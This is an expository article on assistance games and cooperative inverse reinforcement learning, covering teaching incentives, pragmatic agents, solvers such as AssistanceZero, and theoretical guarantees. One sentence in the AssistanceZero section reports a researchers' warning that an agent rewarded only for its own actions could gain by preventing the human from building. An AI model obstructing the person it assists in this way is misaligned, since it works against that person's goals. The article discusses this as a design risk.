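| $A_R$ | the agent's actions | 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips |
| $T$ | probability of each next state, given the state and both actions | new items join the stock |
| $\Theta$ | possible values of $\theta$ | any number from 0 to 1 |
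| $r(s,a_H,a_R;\theta)$ | the shared reward | $\theta$ per paperclip, $1-\theta$ per staple |
| $P_0$ | starting distribution over states and $\theta$ | every $\theta$ equally likely |
| $\gamma$ | discount on later rewards, from 0 to 1 | 1 (no discount) |

The game begins with a random draw of the first state and $\theta$ from $P_0$. Only the human sees $\theta$, but the human and the agent both know the distribution it came from. At each step, both observe the state and choose their actions. Both then receive the reward and see each other's action, and the world moves to its next state.

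The agent receives the reward but does not observe it. If it did, it could often work out $\theta$ directly. Its policy can therefore depend only on past states and actions, while the human's can also depend on $\theta$. The players aim to find the pair of policies with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

The definition assumes that $\theta$ never changes and that the human knows it from the start, but Chan and colleagues found that an agent that ignores a human's own learning can be worse than no help. Other versions of the game change what each player can observe. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), for example, only the human sees a hidden state of the world, and the agent can learn about that state only from her actions.

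### Why the human teaches and the agent learns

Nothing in the game pays the human for teaching. Her reason to do it comes from the way an action affects later rewards. If the agent holds belief $b$ and will hold belief $b'$ after seeing her action, the action is worth

$$Q(s,b,a_H,a_R;\theta)=r_{\text{now}}+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a_H,a_R)\,V(s',b';\theta)$$

to her, where $r_{\text{now}}$ is the shared reward for this step, $T$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$, and $V$ is the total she can expect from that state onwards. The first term is what she gets now. The second depends on what the agent will believe, because its belief determines how it will act on her behalf. She should accept a lower reward now whenever the improvement in the agent's later behaviour is worth more.

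The agent maximises the same reward as the human, averaged over the values of $\theta$ it considers possible. Learning about $\theta$ increases this reward only if it leads to better actions, so the value-of-information calculation follows from the game without a separate rule. The agent would therefore ask the traveller about the trip before asking about the seat.

Researchers who study optimal teaching treat learning as the objective and look for the examples that train a learner best. In a CIRL game, the objective is reward, so the human stops teaching when another lesson would lose more reward than it gains.

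Economists study a related situation, the principal–agent problem, in which an employer has to design pay so that an employee with his own desires will work in the employer's interest. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that the agent has no desires apart from the human's reward and lacks only information about it. The incentives above therefore hold for an agent that really has $r_\theta$ as its objective, which training may or may not be able to produce.

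### One decision problem instead of two

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turn the game into a POMDP with a single decision-maker. This avoids the endless regress that can seem to arise when two players reason about each other, where the agent has a belief about $\theta$, the human has a belief about the agent's belief, the agent has a belief about that, and so on.

Imagine a coordinator who sees everything that both players can see, but not $\theta$. At each step the coordinator tells the agent what to do and hands the human a rule, such as "make two staples if $\theta$ is below 0.4, and one of each otherwise". The human looks at her own $\theta$ and follows the rule. The coordinator then sees her action and updates a belief about $\theta$, as the agent would:

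$$b'(\theta)\propto b(\theta)\,\pi_H(a_H\mid s,b,\theta)$$

where $\pi_H$ is the rule. Anything two players could achieve together, a coordinator could achieve by issuing the right instructions, so solving the coordinator's problem also gives the best pair of policies.

Reducing the game to a single coordinator's problem does little to simplify most cooperative games with private information. Each player may have seen things the other has not, so the coordinator has to track every history each could have had. The general problem, called a decentralised POMDP, is NEXP-complete, and general algorithms for it take doubly exponential time. In a CIRL game, the only private information is $\theta$, which the human sees once, at the start. The coordinator's problem therefore has only $|S|\times|\Theta|$ hidden states.

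Some optimal pair of policies therefore depends on the past only through the current state and the agent's belief, which makes the belief a sufficient statistic. Two histories that leave the agent in the same state with the same belief call for the same action, because the rest of the past does not affect what happens next. The human can work out the agent's belief because she has seen everything the agent has seen.

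The reduced problem can still be very large, because the coordinator chooses a rule that assigns the human an action for each possible value of $\theta$, instead of choosing a single action. With three actions and ten possible values of $\theta$, there are $3^{10}=59{,}049$ rules to consider at every step, so the reduction alone is not enough for an efficient algorithm.

The reduction also assumes that the two players can agree on everything before the human learns $\theta$. The update above uses $\pi_H$, the rule the human follows, which the agent knows only because the coordinator issued it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state that finding the best pair of policies is different from solving the game in practice, since nobody can program the human, though they suggest that the calculation might help train people to be better teachers. They leave open how a person and an agent who start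 independently would arrive at matching policies. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell broadly accepted the host's description of assistance games as a method of analysis that helps a designer notice the problems of specifying what she wants.

### Paperclips and staples

The office-supplies game has two rounds. The human makes two items while the agent watches, and then the agent makes its much larger batch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the term "apprenticeship CIRL game" for games with this structure, in which the human can teach only in a learning phase before the agent acts by itself.

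In the last round the agent will learn nothing more, so it should act as if $\theta$ were equal to the average of its belief, $\bar\theta$. Ninety staples are then worth $90(1-\bar\theta)$, ninety paperclips are worth $90\bar\theta$, and fifty of each are worth 50 whatever $\theta$ is. The mixed batch is best when $\bar\theta$ lies between $4/9$ and $5/9$.

Suppose the human ignores the agent and makes whatever is worth most to her. Two staples are worth $2(1-\theta)$, two paperclips $2\theta$, and one of each 1. She makes two staples if $\theta$ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. She makes one of each only if $\theta$ is exactly 0.5, which almost never happens. This is the kind of expert demonstration that inverse reinforcement learning assumes. If the agent expects such a demonstration and sees two staples, it averages over all values of $\theta$ from 0 to 0.5, which gives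 $\bar\theta=0.25$, and makes 90 staples. If it saw one of each, it would conclude that $\theta=0.5$ and make 50 of each.

A human who knows how the agent will respond should take its output into account. If she makes two staples, 92 staples are made in all, worth $92(1-\theta)$. If she makes one of each, she gets 1 from her own work and 50 from the agent's. The two choices are equally good when

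$$92(1-\theta)=51,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\theta=\frac{41}{92}\approx0.446$$

By symmetry, one of each stops being best above $51/92\approx0.554$. Between those thresholds she should make one of each, even though this is never the most valuable thing to make on its own except at 0.5. For $\theta=0.49$, the figures are:

| The human makes | Worth | The agent makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
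| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51.00 |

She gives up 0.02 and the agent's output improves by 4.1.

The expert's demonstration is a poor lesson because it reveals which product she prefers but not how strongly. She makes two staples whether $\theta$ is 0.05, when the agent should make only staples, or 0.49, when the agent should make both products. She does not use the action that could distinguish these cases.

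With the new thresholds, neither player can gain by changing policy alone. If the human makes two staples, the agent now averages over values from 0 to 0.446 and still makes 90 staples. If the human makes one of each, the agent's average is 0.5 and it still makes 50 of each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to prove that, in some apprenticeship games, the human's best response to an agent that expects expert demonstrations is to give a different kind of demonstration.

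The theorem shows that such games exist but doesn't show that the effect is usually large. Averaged over all values of $\theta$, the total is 69.00 with expert demonstrations and 69.27 with teaching. If the agent knew $\theta$ from the start, the total would be 69.28, so teaching recovers nearly all of a small possible gain. The loss from expert demonstrations falls on the roughly one in nine humans whose preferences are close to balanced.

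### Teaching in a navigation task

The gain was much larger in the paper's experiment, where the agent had more to learn. A simulated human steered a robot around a grid for the first half of the steps, and the agent controlled it for the second half. The reward was a weighted sum of either 3 or 10 features, each strongest at one point on the map and fading with distance. The agent was given the locations of these points but not the weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew 500 random sets of weights and compared two kinds of demonstrator on each.

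The expert went straight to the place with the highest reward and stayed there. The other demonstrator, the teacher, chose its path $\tau$ by an approximate rule:

$$\tau=\arg\max_\tau\;\phi(\tau)^\top\theta-\eta\,\lVert\phi_\theta-\phi(\tau)\rVert^2$$

Here $\phi(\tau)$ is the path's feature totals, and $\phi_\theta$ is the totals the agent would expect, on average, from someone with the true weights. The teacher seeks reward but incurs a penalty, scaled by $\eta$, for a path that would mislead the agent about the weights. In the paper's illustrated example, the teacher visited both areas of high reward, and the agent inferred a much more accurate map of the rewards.

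| Features | Demonstrator | Regret | Squared error in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | expert | 11.3 | 9.7 |
| 3 | teacher | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 10 | expert | 16.1 | 15.3 |
| 10 | teacher | 4.3 | 13.3 |

Regret is again the reward the agent loses by not acting on the true weights. With ten features, the teacher reduced it by almost three quarters, although the agent's estimate of the weights improved only slightly. The agent had learned what it needed to act but was still wrong about much of the rest. Regret fell by nearly the same amount in both settings, 11.8 points with ten features and 11.1 with three, and the proportional drop was larger with three, although the paper describes the advantage of teaching as especially large with ten.

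Throughout, the agent used maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that the demonstrator is trying to collect reward and does so with some noise. That assumption fit the expert better than the teacher, yet the agent did better with the teacher. A more accurate assumption about the human therefore does not guarantee better results if her behavior is uninformative.

No people took part in the experiment. The teacher knew the true weights, the features and the agent's algorithm, and the researchers tuned $\eta$ before the game. So the experiment measures what good teaching could achieve with this agent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected experienced users to learn to demonstrate this way, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

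### Pedagogic humans and pragmatic agents

The agent in the navigation task did not take into account that a human was teaching it. An agent with an accurate model of how the human was teaching could draw stronger conclusions.

The office-supplies game shows why the assumption of prior coordination matters. Suppose the agent reads two paperclips as a request for staples, and two staples as a request for paperclips. A human with $\theta=0.2$ who knows this should make two paperclips. She gets 0.4 from them and 72 from the agent's 90 staples, for a total of 72.4, close to the 73.6 she would get under the ordinary reading. This arrangement is stable because neither player gains by abandoning it alone. If she follows the ordinary reading while the agent follows the reversed one, the total falls to 19.6.

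In an example from *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017), a human can press a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object. Matching the colours feels natural, but swapping them works just as well if both players do it. People tend to settle on the option that stands out, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point, and Fisac and colleagues think agents will need to take this into account.

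Their own proposal replaces the perfectly rational human with a model from cognitive science. The human is pedagogic: she considers how her actions will change the agent's belief. The agent is pragmatic: it interprets her actions on the assumption that she is doing so, much as a listener infers what a speaker means from what she chose to say. She is still Boltzmann-rational, but she weighs her options by their full value $Q$, which includes the effect on the agent's belief:

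$$\pi_H(a_H\mid s,b,a_R;\theta)\propto e^{\beta Q(s,b,a_H,a_R;\theta)}$$

The value of an action depends on the belief it will produce, the belief depends on how likely each type of human was to take that action, and that likelihood depends on the action's value. Fisac and colleagues handle this circularity by computing a fixed point, a set of values and beliefs that are consistent with each other, working backwards from the last step of the task. They also let the human see the agent's action before choosing hers, because people can usually predict a movement from its beginning.

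A simulated kitchen called ChefWorld illustrates how an agent's interpretation of human actions affects what it learns. The human wants soup, but the agent initially believes she wants salad. Both recipes need chopped tomatoes and toasted bread. Only the salad needs spinach, and only the agent can purée the tomatoes for the soup. On her second turn, the human waits. A literal agent assumes she acts as if the agent already knew the recipe, so her waiting gives it too little evidence to change its belief. A pragmatic agent reasons that she would have used the turn to add spinach if she wanted salad, and it switches to soup. The human acts the same way in both cases, so the improvement comes entirely from how the agent interprets her actions.

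With four recipes and no initial leaning towards any of them, the probabilities of cooking the right meal were:

| Human's reliability | Standard inverse reinforcement learning | Pedagogic human, pragmatic agent |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta=1$ | 24% | 29% |
| $\beta=2.5$ | 38% | 70% |
| $\beta=5$ | 46% | 97% |
| perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

A moderately reliable human ($\beta=2.5$) who teaches does about as well as a perfectly rational one who doesn't. At $\beta=1$, teaching makes little difference because the human's actions are mostly noise and so teach the agent little. Both the human's behaviour and the agent's interpretation of it changed in this comparison, so the table does not show how much each contributed.

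The humans were simulated, and they followed exactly the model that the agent assumed. Fisac and colleagues base that model on research into how people teach each other, and cite evidence that people are good at finding such fixed points. This gives some reason to expect the model to work with real users, but a kitchen agent differs from a human pupil, and its user may have no idea what it currently believes. A pragmatic agent would also take a pause as a hint about soup even if she had paused because the phone rang.

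Agents can also influence what the human reveals. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) describes a maze in which a human walks towards a target that only she knows, while the agent decides which doors to unlock. The agent commits to a policy first and the human responds to it. If only one route is open, she may take it whatever her target is, but if two are open, her choice gives the agent some evidence of where she is going. Choosing which doors to unlock is therefore a kind of unspoken query. In mazes and randomly generated problems, Kleine Büning and colleagues found that an agent that varied the environment in this way estimated the reward function much better than one that watched the human in a fixed environment. Like the other experiments here, these used simulated humans.

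### Learning and acting in a single plan

In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, Rohin Shah and colleagues argue against having an agent learn the reward function first and act on it afterwards. Shah also explained the argument in an interview with the podcast TalkRL. In what they call reward learning, one module interacts with the human and estimates the reward function, possibly as a probability distribution. Another module then uses this estimate to maximise expected reward, without asking the human anything more. In assistance, a single agent does both, and treats a question as one more action that it can take at any point in its plan.

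Shah's example is an agent that has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry. The crust is the same for all three, so the agent should make the crust, wait for Alice to come home, ask her which filling she wants, and then finish the pie. Reward learning cannot produce this plan, because the agent has to start acting before it has finished learning.

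To illustrate the size of the difference with invented numbers, suppose that each of the three pies is equally likely to be the right one, and that the right pie is worth 10 points and a wrong one nothing. The crust takes an hour, filling and baking take another, and Alice loses 2 points for each hour she has to wait after getting home.

| Plan | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Guess, and have a pie ready when she arrives | 3.3 |
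| Wait, ask, then make the whole pie | 6 |
| Make the crust, ask, then finish the pie | 8 |

Shah and colleagues also show that reward learning is equivalent to a restricted form of assistance in which all communication comes before any other action. An agent without this restriction can choose any plan available to a restricted agent, as well as others, so in theory its best plan is at least as good. In practice, it may do worse if the larger planning problem is too hard to solve well or if its model of the human is wrong.

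The agent will leave the crust empty until Alice arrives only if it expects to know more soon. Running the separate modules in a loop, so that the agent updates its estimate whenever it gets new information and then plans again, helps but is not enough if the acting module still plans as though the estimate will never change. The agent will then make the crust, add the most likely filling and have the wrong pie in the oven when Alice walks in.

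Shah separates what an agent does from how developers train it. Developers could use demonstrations, comparisons or corrections to train a system that then behaves like the assistant in the game, asking about the filling at the right moment. The argument is therefore directed at agents that stop learning about the human once they begin to act, however they were trained.

An agent that expects to learn more about its objective can also be more careful about side effects. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) studies an assistance game in which the agent starts with an imperfect proxy reward and learns the true objective at a later step. The paper shows that the best policy trades off the proxy reward against the agent's ability to carry out a range of future tasks. An agent that might be asked for any of three pies should avoid using up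 the only apples on a guess, even if apple is the most likely request. How much the agent gains by acting before it learns which pie Alice wants depends on what the possible objectives have in common. If each pie needed its own kind of crust and Alice had no strong favourite, the agent could do little of use before she came home.

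## Computing good policies for assistance games

Combining learning and acting in a single plan helps only if the plan can be computed. Exact methods work only for small games. Methods for larger games are approximate, and most of them assume a model of how the human behaves.

### Why planning over beliefs is expensive

In an MDP, the agent needs one action for each state, but in a POMDP it needs a conditional plan, which specifies an action to take now and, for each observation that might follow, another plan for the rest of the task. For example, the agent baking Alice's pie could make the crust, then add apples if she says "apple", blueberries if she says "blueberry" and cherries otherwise. The number of such plans grows extremely fast with their length. With three actions and three possible observations, there are 81 plans of two steps, about 1.6 million of three steps and about $10^{19}$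 of four.

The value of a plan depends on $\theta$, so a planner records the plan's value for each hidden state in a list called an α-vector. The plan's value under a belief $b$ is the average of that list, weighted by $b$. Value iteration, the standard exact method, builds plans backwards from the last step and discards those that are not the best under any belief.

The coordinator's choice of a rule for the human is a second source of growth in an assistance game. In the earlier example with 59,049 rules, if the agent has three actions, the coordinator has 177,147 options at every step.

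Fixing the human's policy removes this second source. If the agent knows the probability $\pi_H(a_H\mid s,\theta)$ of each human action, there is no rule left to choose, and the human becomes part of the environment:

$$P(s',a_H\mid s,a_R,\theta)=T(s'\mid s,a_H,a_R)\,\pi_H(a_H\mid s,\theta)$$

The game is now a single-agent POMDP, like Fern and colleagues' hidden-goal model, and its solution is the agent's best response to a human who does not adapt to the agent. The agent's plan must still branch on everything the human might do, so the first kind of growth remains.

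### Computing the human's choice inside the plan

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to avoid searching through the human's decision rules while still modelling her as someone who adapts. Value iteration works backwards, so each plan it evaluates already specifies how the agent will respond to each human action. Because the human knows $\theta$, the planner can work out which action she would take by calculating what each one is worth to her.

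Let $\sigma$ be a plan that starts with the agent's action $a_R$, and let $\sigma(a_H)$ be the plan that the agent follows after it sees $a_H$. The human's action is worth

$$Q_H(a_H)=\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a_H,a_R)\,\alpha_{\sigma(a_H)}(s',\theta)$$

and the value of the whole plan is

$$\alpha_\sigma(s,\theta)=r(s;\theta)+\gamma\sum_{a_H}\pi_H(a_H\mid Q_H)\,Q_H(a_H)$$

A perfectly rational human puts all her probability on the action with the highest $Q_H$. The formula also works for a Boltzmann-rational human, or for any other human whose choices depend only on these values. At each step the planner now chooses among only the agent's own actions, so in the example above it has three options instead of 177,147. Malik and colleagues proved that the result is still optimal.

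Malik and colleagues' test game is a kitchen where each player can add one unit of an ingredient, or nothing, per turn. A sandwich takes one meat and two bread, and soup takes one meat, one bread and two tomatoes. Suppose the agent plans to add meat, then finish the soup if the human adds tomatoes and finish the sandwich if she waits. A human who wants soup gets 1 point by adding tomatoes and 0 by waiting, while one who wants a sandwich gets 0 by adding tomatoes and 1 by waiting. The planner works out the human's choice in each case from these payoffs and gives the plan a value of 1 for either recipe. In the computed solution, the human behaves this way. She waits if she wants a sandwich, even though adding bread would be useful, because bread goes into both recipes and would leave the agent unsure which one she wants.

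With two ingredients, the times to find an optimal policy were:

| Possible recipes | Standard value iteration | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

Adding ingredients made the problem harder than adding recipes did, since each ingredient gives both players another action and makes the plans branch more. With three ingredients, the modified method took five seconds, while the standard one had not finished after two hours. For larger games, Malik and colleagues built the same update into approximate solvers, one of which handled a kitchen with about $10^{10}$ states. The improvement was smaller with these solvers. With four recipes, four ingredients and 30,000 samples, their version of a tree-search solver earned 0.63 on average and the original earned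 0.43, though both figures varied a lot.

The update removes the explosion in the number of possible rules for the human, but the agent still has to plan over beliefs. According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, this planning remains too slow for an agent to do while it works.

### Building houses with an unknown blueprint

Laidlaw and colleagues studied a much larger game. They fixed the human's policy and trained a neural network to respond to it. In their version of Minecraft, a human and an agent build a house together on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 cells, and only the human can see the blueprint. Each cell holds one of ten block types, including air. A player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. There are over 20,000 possible actions in total, though only a few are legal at any moment.

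The blueprint is $\theta$. There are about $10^{400}$ possible blueprints, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. The blueprints come from houses that people designed for an earlier research project, so they have regularities an agent can learn, such as level floors and symmetrical roofs. Laidlaw and colleagues trained the agent on one set of houses and tested it on another. The agent can help with some jobs, such as digging out the foundation, while it knows very little about the house, but it needs much more specific information to help with decorations.

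Both players gain a point when an action brings the building one step closer to the blueprint and lose a point when an action takes it one step further away. Suppose 40% of an untrained agent's blocks bring the building closer and the other 60% take it further away. The agent loses 0.2 points per block on average, so it would score higher by doing nothing.

This is roughly what happened with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method. Such methods try out actions and make the ones that led to higher reward more likely. The reward here was very noisy because it included points for the human's actions, which the agent influences only indirectly, and because even a sensible guess about the house sometimes lost a point. Early in training, the clearest pattern was that placing and breaking blocks tended to lose points, so the agent learned to build almost nothing.

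Laidlaw and colleagues slightly improved PPO's performance by rewarding the agent only for its own actions and adding a training signal for choosing the right block type. They warn that the first change means the agent is no longer playing an assistance game and could be dangerous, since an agent rewarded only for its own blocks may gain by preventing the human from placing hers.

### Predicting the goal, then planning

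PPO has to learn what the human wants and what to do about it from the same noisy signal. AssistanceZero separates the two. It extends AlphaZero, a system that learned chess and Go by combining a neural network with tree search. AlphaZero's search needs to know the reward and the next state after each move. In an assistance game the agent knows neither, because the reward depends on $\theta$ and the next state depends on what the human does. AssistanceZero's network therefore has four outputs, each computed from the history $h$ of everything the agent has seen:

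- a policy $\pi(a_R\mid h)$, which suggests actions for the agent;
- a value $\hat V(h)$, which estimates the total reward still to come;
- a prediction $\hat p(\theta\mid h)$ of the blueprint, which serves as the agent's belief;
- a prediction $\hat p(a_H\mid h)$ of the human's next action.

AlphaZero has only the first two. With the other two, the agent can search ahead as follows.

1. Starting from the current history, it picks an action that has done well in the search so far, or one that the policy output favours but the search has rarely tried.
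2. It draws a human action at random from its prediction of what she will do.
3. It works out the resulting state from the rules of the game and estimates the reward by averaging over its belief about the blueprint.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a history that is new to the search tree. The network estimates the value of that history, and the agent uses the estimate to update its scores for the actions that led there.

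The agent runs this simulation 100 times per move during training and then favours the actions it tried most often. Because the reward is a sum over blocks, the agent can take the average in step 3 using only a probability for each block type in each cell, without listing $10^{400}$ blueprints. If a cell is 70% likely to be stone and 30% likely to be empty in the finished house, placing stone there is worth $0.7-0.3=0.4$ points.

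After a batch of play, the training procedure adjusts the network to reduce the loss

$$L=\lambda_1 D(\pi^{\text{search}}\,\|\,\pi)+\lambda_2(\hat V-G)^2-\lambda_3\log\hat p(\theta)+\lambda_4 D(\hat p\,\|\,\hat p_{\text{old}})-\lambda_5\log\hat p(a_H)$$

averaged over the steps of play. Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and the $\lambda$s are weights. The first term moves the policy towards the choices that the search arrived at. The second compares the value estimate with $G$, the discounted reward that the players went on to collect. The third and fifth penalise the network for giving low probability to the true blueprint and to the human's actual action. The network tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently, so the fourth term keeps its belief close to the one it held when it played that step. The procedure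 can use the true blueprint because the simulator drew it, even though the agent never sees it during play.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tested all the methods with a simulated human that imitates real players, over 1,000 houses per method:

| Agent | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (human alone) | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, network with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
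| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

With the recurrent version of PPO, whose network has a memory, the human needed about as many actions as she did alone. With AssistanceZero, she needed 42 fewer than alone, and more of the house was built. Switching off the search during testing made no difference, so the trained policy had learned what the search found. Without memory, AssistanceZero contributed nothing to the house.

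Adding a goal-prediction output to the best version of PPO lowered the agent's share from 7.2% to 2.8%. This suggests that learning to predict the goal isn't enough, and that the agent has to plan with its predictions. The comparison between PPO and AssistanceZero isn't perfectly even, since AssistanceZero trained on more play (500 rounds against 300 of the same size).

### Choosing a human model

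All of this depends on the human model, the program that plays the human in training. It is both the user simulator and the response model, because the agent learns what human actions mean by watching it. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models. Two chose actions to maximise reward, one trained with PPO to be approximately Boltzmann-rational and the other with AlphaZero. Three imitated recordings of five people building 18 houses, half of the houses built alone and half with help from an experienced player. The last three used piKL, a tree search guided by one of the imitation models, to find moves that are both useful and typical of a person.

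The table lists the two reward-maximising models and, for the other models, the versions trained on all 18 recordings. The second column gives cross-entropy, measured on people building alone. It is lower when a model gives higher probability to the actions people took.

| Human model | Cross-entropy | House built after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
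| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation plus planning | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

The reward-maximising models built much faster than people and predicted their actions badly. The model that used imitation alone predicted individual actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it fell far behind real builders. Adding planning to imitation made the predictions slightly worse but brought the building speed close to people's.

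Laidlaw and colleagues trained one agent with each of the eight human models and tested every agent with all eight. Agents trained with models that combine imitation and planning generally did best, and those trained with the two reward-maximising models did worst. They chose the version in the table because it predicted people well, built at a human pace and produced an agent that also worked with other models. The result casts some doubt on the assumption, common in research on assistance games, that humans are Boltzmann-rational, but it comes from one task and recordings of five people.

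### The test with real people

In the user study, sixteen people each built one house five times, first for practice and then under four conditions in varying order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human player, and with an agent trained by supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuned agent first learned to predict a builder's actions from 10,000 simulated episodes, then to copy the experienced helper in the recordings. Participants did not know which helper they had.

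| Helper | Average helpfulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 |
| Expert human | 4.0 |

People also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, if it had built the walls too high and the human broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

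The fine-tuned agent was a fairly weak baseline because it had only nine recordings of expert help to copy, although Laidlaw and colleagues tried 540 combinations of training settings for it. They did not train an agent with RLHF, partly because it is hard to judge a single step such as moving left. The study shows that the method can help real people in a complicated task, but not that it beats RLHF. The participants also had a complete blueprint, so they did not have to work out what they wanted.

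AssistanceZero had no action for asking a question in words, so it learned about the house from what the human built and broke. It could in principle have placed a single block as a query, to see whether she would remove it, but the study measured how much the agent helped, not whether it did this. The results are good evidence for acting under uncertainty and learning from corrections, but much weaker evidence for the kind of verbal questioning that REVOIR does.

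Laidlaw and colleagues suggest, but have not built, an extension of the approach to language models. Chat messages would be the actions, and a written description of a task would be $\theta$. One language model would play the human, and another would judge whether the task was completed. An agent trained this way would have an incentive to ask clarifying questions, because the judge would score the outcome of the whole conversation. The system would depend as heavily on its simulated human as the Minecraft agent does.

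### Guarantees for repeated games

AssistanceZero has no guarantee about how close its policy is to the best one. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove such a guarantee for a simpler game played over many rounds. In each round, the human sees her current preference and acts, the agent sees her action and responds, and both receive a reward. Her preference may change between rounds, but not in response to the players' actions. Unlike in the original CIRL game, the agent sees the reward.

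Suppose Alice is equally likely to want an apple, blueberry or cherry pie, and can communicate only by ringing a bell once or twice. The agent's policy is a list of pairs, such as "one ring, apple" and "two rings, blueberry". Alice will use whichever pair serves her best, so for each pie she might want, the list is worth as much as its best pair. The first pair alone satisfies her a third of the time, and adding the second raises this to two thirds. If the second pair were "two rings, apple", it would add nothing.

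An addition helps less the more the list already covers, a property called submodularity. Finding the best list can take exponential time. For example, there are three billion ways to assign three responses to twenty signals. But efficient algorithms for submodular problems can reach $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible value. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use this to show that the players can learn to get at least 63% of the reward the best fixed pair of policies would have gotten in the long run. Alice would then get the right pie at least 42% of the time, although a game this small is easy to solve exactly.

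They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in every game unless RP = NP, which computer scientists widely doubt. This is a worst-case result, so particular games may be much easier.

Over $T$ rounds, the players' total shortfall from the 63% mark grows no faster than about $T^{3/4}$, so the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If the players agree on a code beforehand, the bound improves to about $\sqrt T$, because the human can spell out a new policy as a string of actions and the agent doesn't have to find it by trial and error. For 10,000 rounds, $T^{3/4}$ is 1,000 and $\sqrt T$ is 100, though both bounds are also multiplied by factors that depend on the number of actions.

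The agent keeps a separate learning algorithm for each human action and needs to know only its own options and the rewards it receives. The human's part is much less realistic, because she has to compute a good pair of policies from all her past preferences, follow her own policy from that pair, and change the pair only rarely. The guarantee also does not cover a long task with one fixed preference, the situation CIRL originally described. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave that case open.

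### Games that one action can settle

In some games the human can reveal her goal completely with her first action. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* illustrates this with a block-building task that starts with two blocks stacked one on top of the other. The human places a third block and the agent places a fourth. One possible shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top.

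Suppose the agent gives the first shape a probability of 0.2, and the human, who wants that shape, puts her block at the side. An agent that assumes she ignores its learning reasons that somebody who wanted the first shape would certainly do this, and somebody who wanted the second would do it half the time. Its belief in the first shape rises to

$$\frac{0.2\times1}{0.2\times1+0.8\times0.5}=\frac13$$

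The agent still considers the second shape more likely, so it puts its block on top and builds the wrong shape. Assuming the human is more rational doesn't help, because both orders are rational for somebody who wants the second shape. If the agent initially gives the first shape a probability below a third, the human has no way to get that shape.

A pragmatic agent also takes into account that the human knows it is learning. A human who wanted the second shape would then start on top, since that rules out the first shape. If the human instead places a block at the side, the agent's belief in the first shape goes to 1.

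*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* proves that this single round of reasoning gives an optimal solution to the whole game under two conditions. The actions a teaching human would choose for different goals must not overlap, and signalling must leave the players able to achieve everything they could have achieved if the agent had known the goal from the start. The algorithm checks both conditions, and its running time is proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions for each player.

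These conditions exclude many games. The human needs at least one separate action for each goal, so the Minecraft game, with over 20,000 actions and $10^{400}$ goals, can't qualify. The paperclip game doesn't meet them either, because the human had to give up 0.02 points to send her signal. The proof covers only the limit in which the human makes no mistakes. The paper checks the method by calculation on the block example, without human participants.

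### Helping without inferring the goal

All the agents so far either keep a belief about what the human wants or learn from the rewards they receive. *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play* (Isa, Burden and Ratliff, 2026) describes a helper that does neither. The human repeatedly adjusts her action to lower a cost that only she knows, and the helper adjusts its own action in response to hers, without seeing the cost or its slope or trying to reconstruct them. Isa and colleagues prove that the pair converges to the best joint behaviour if the cost meets two conditions. It must slope noticeably wherever it is above its minimum, which rules out false low points where learning could get stuck, and its slope can't change too abruptly.

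They tested the helper with people and with a reinforcement learning agent balancing a pole on a cart, and report consistent convergence. According to Isa's poster, there were 80 participants, ten for each starting point. An earlier paper on what appears to be the same algorithm, *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (2025), explains that the experimenters prescribed the participants' cost function so they could check whether the helper had found the minimum. This design does not show how well the method works when people pursue their own goals.

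For a repeated adjustment such as tuning a machine to its operator, this approach could avoid the computation needed to plan over beliefs. But the helper needs many rounds with a human who keeps responding to it, so the approach does not suit a traveller who books one trip. The helper also never forms an explicit estimate of the human's reward function that it could apply to a different task.

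## When the agent's model of the human is wrong

Every belief update so far has relied on a response model, and the agent can assume the wrong one. If the traveller answers with $\beta=0.2$ but the agent assumes $\beta=1$, one answer of "flight" raises its belief that she is the time type to 0.998 instead of 0.84.

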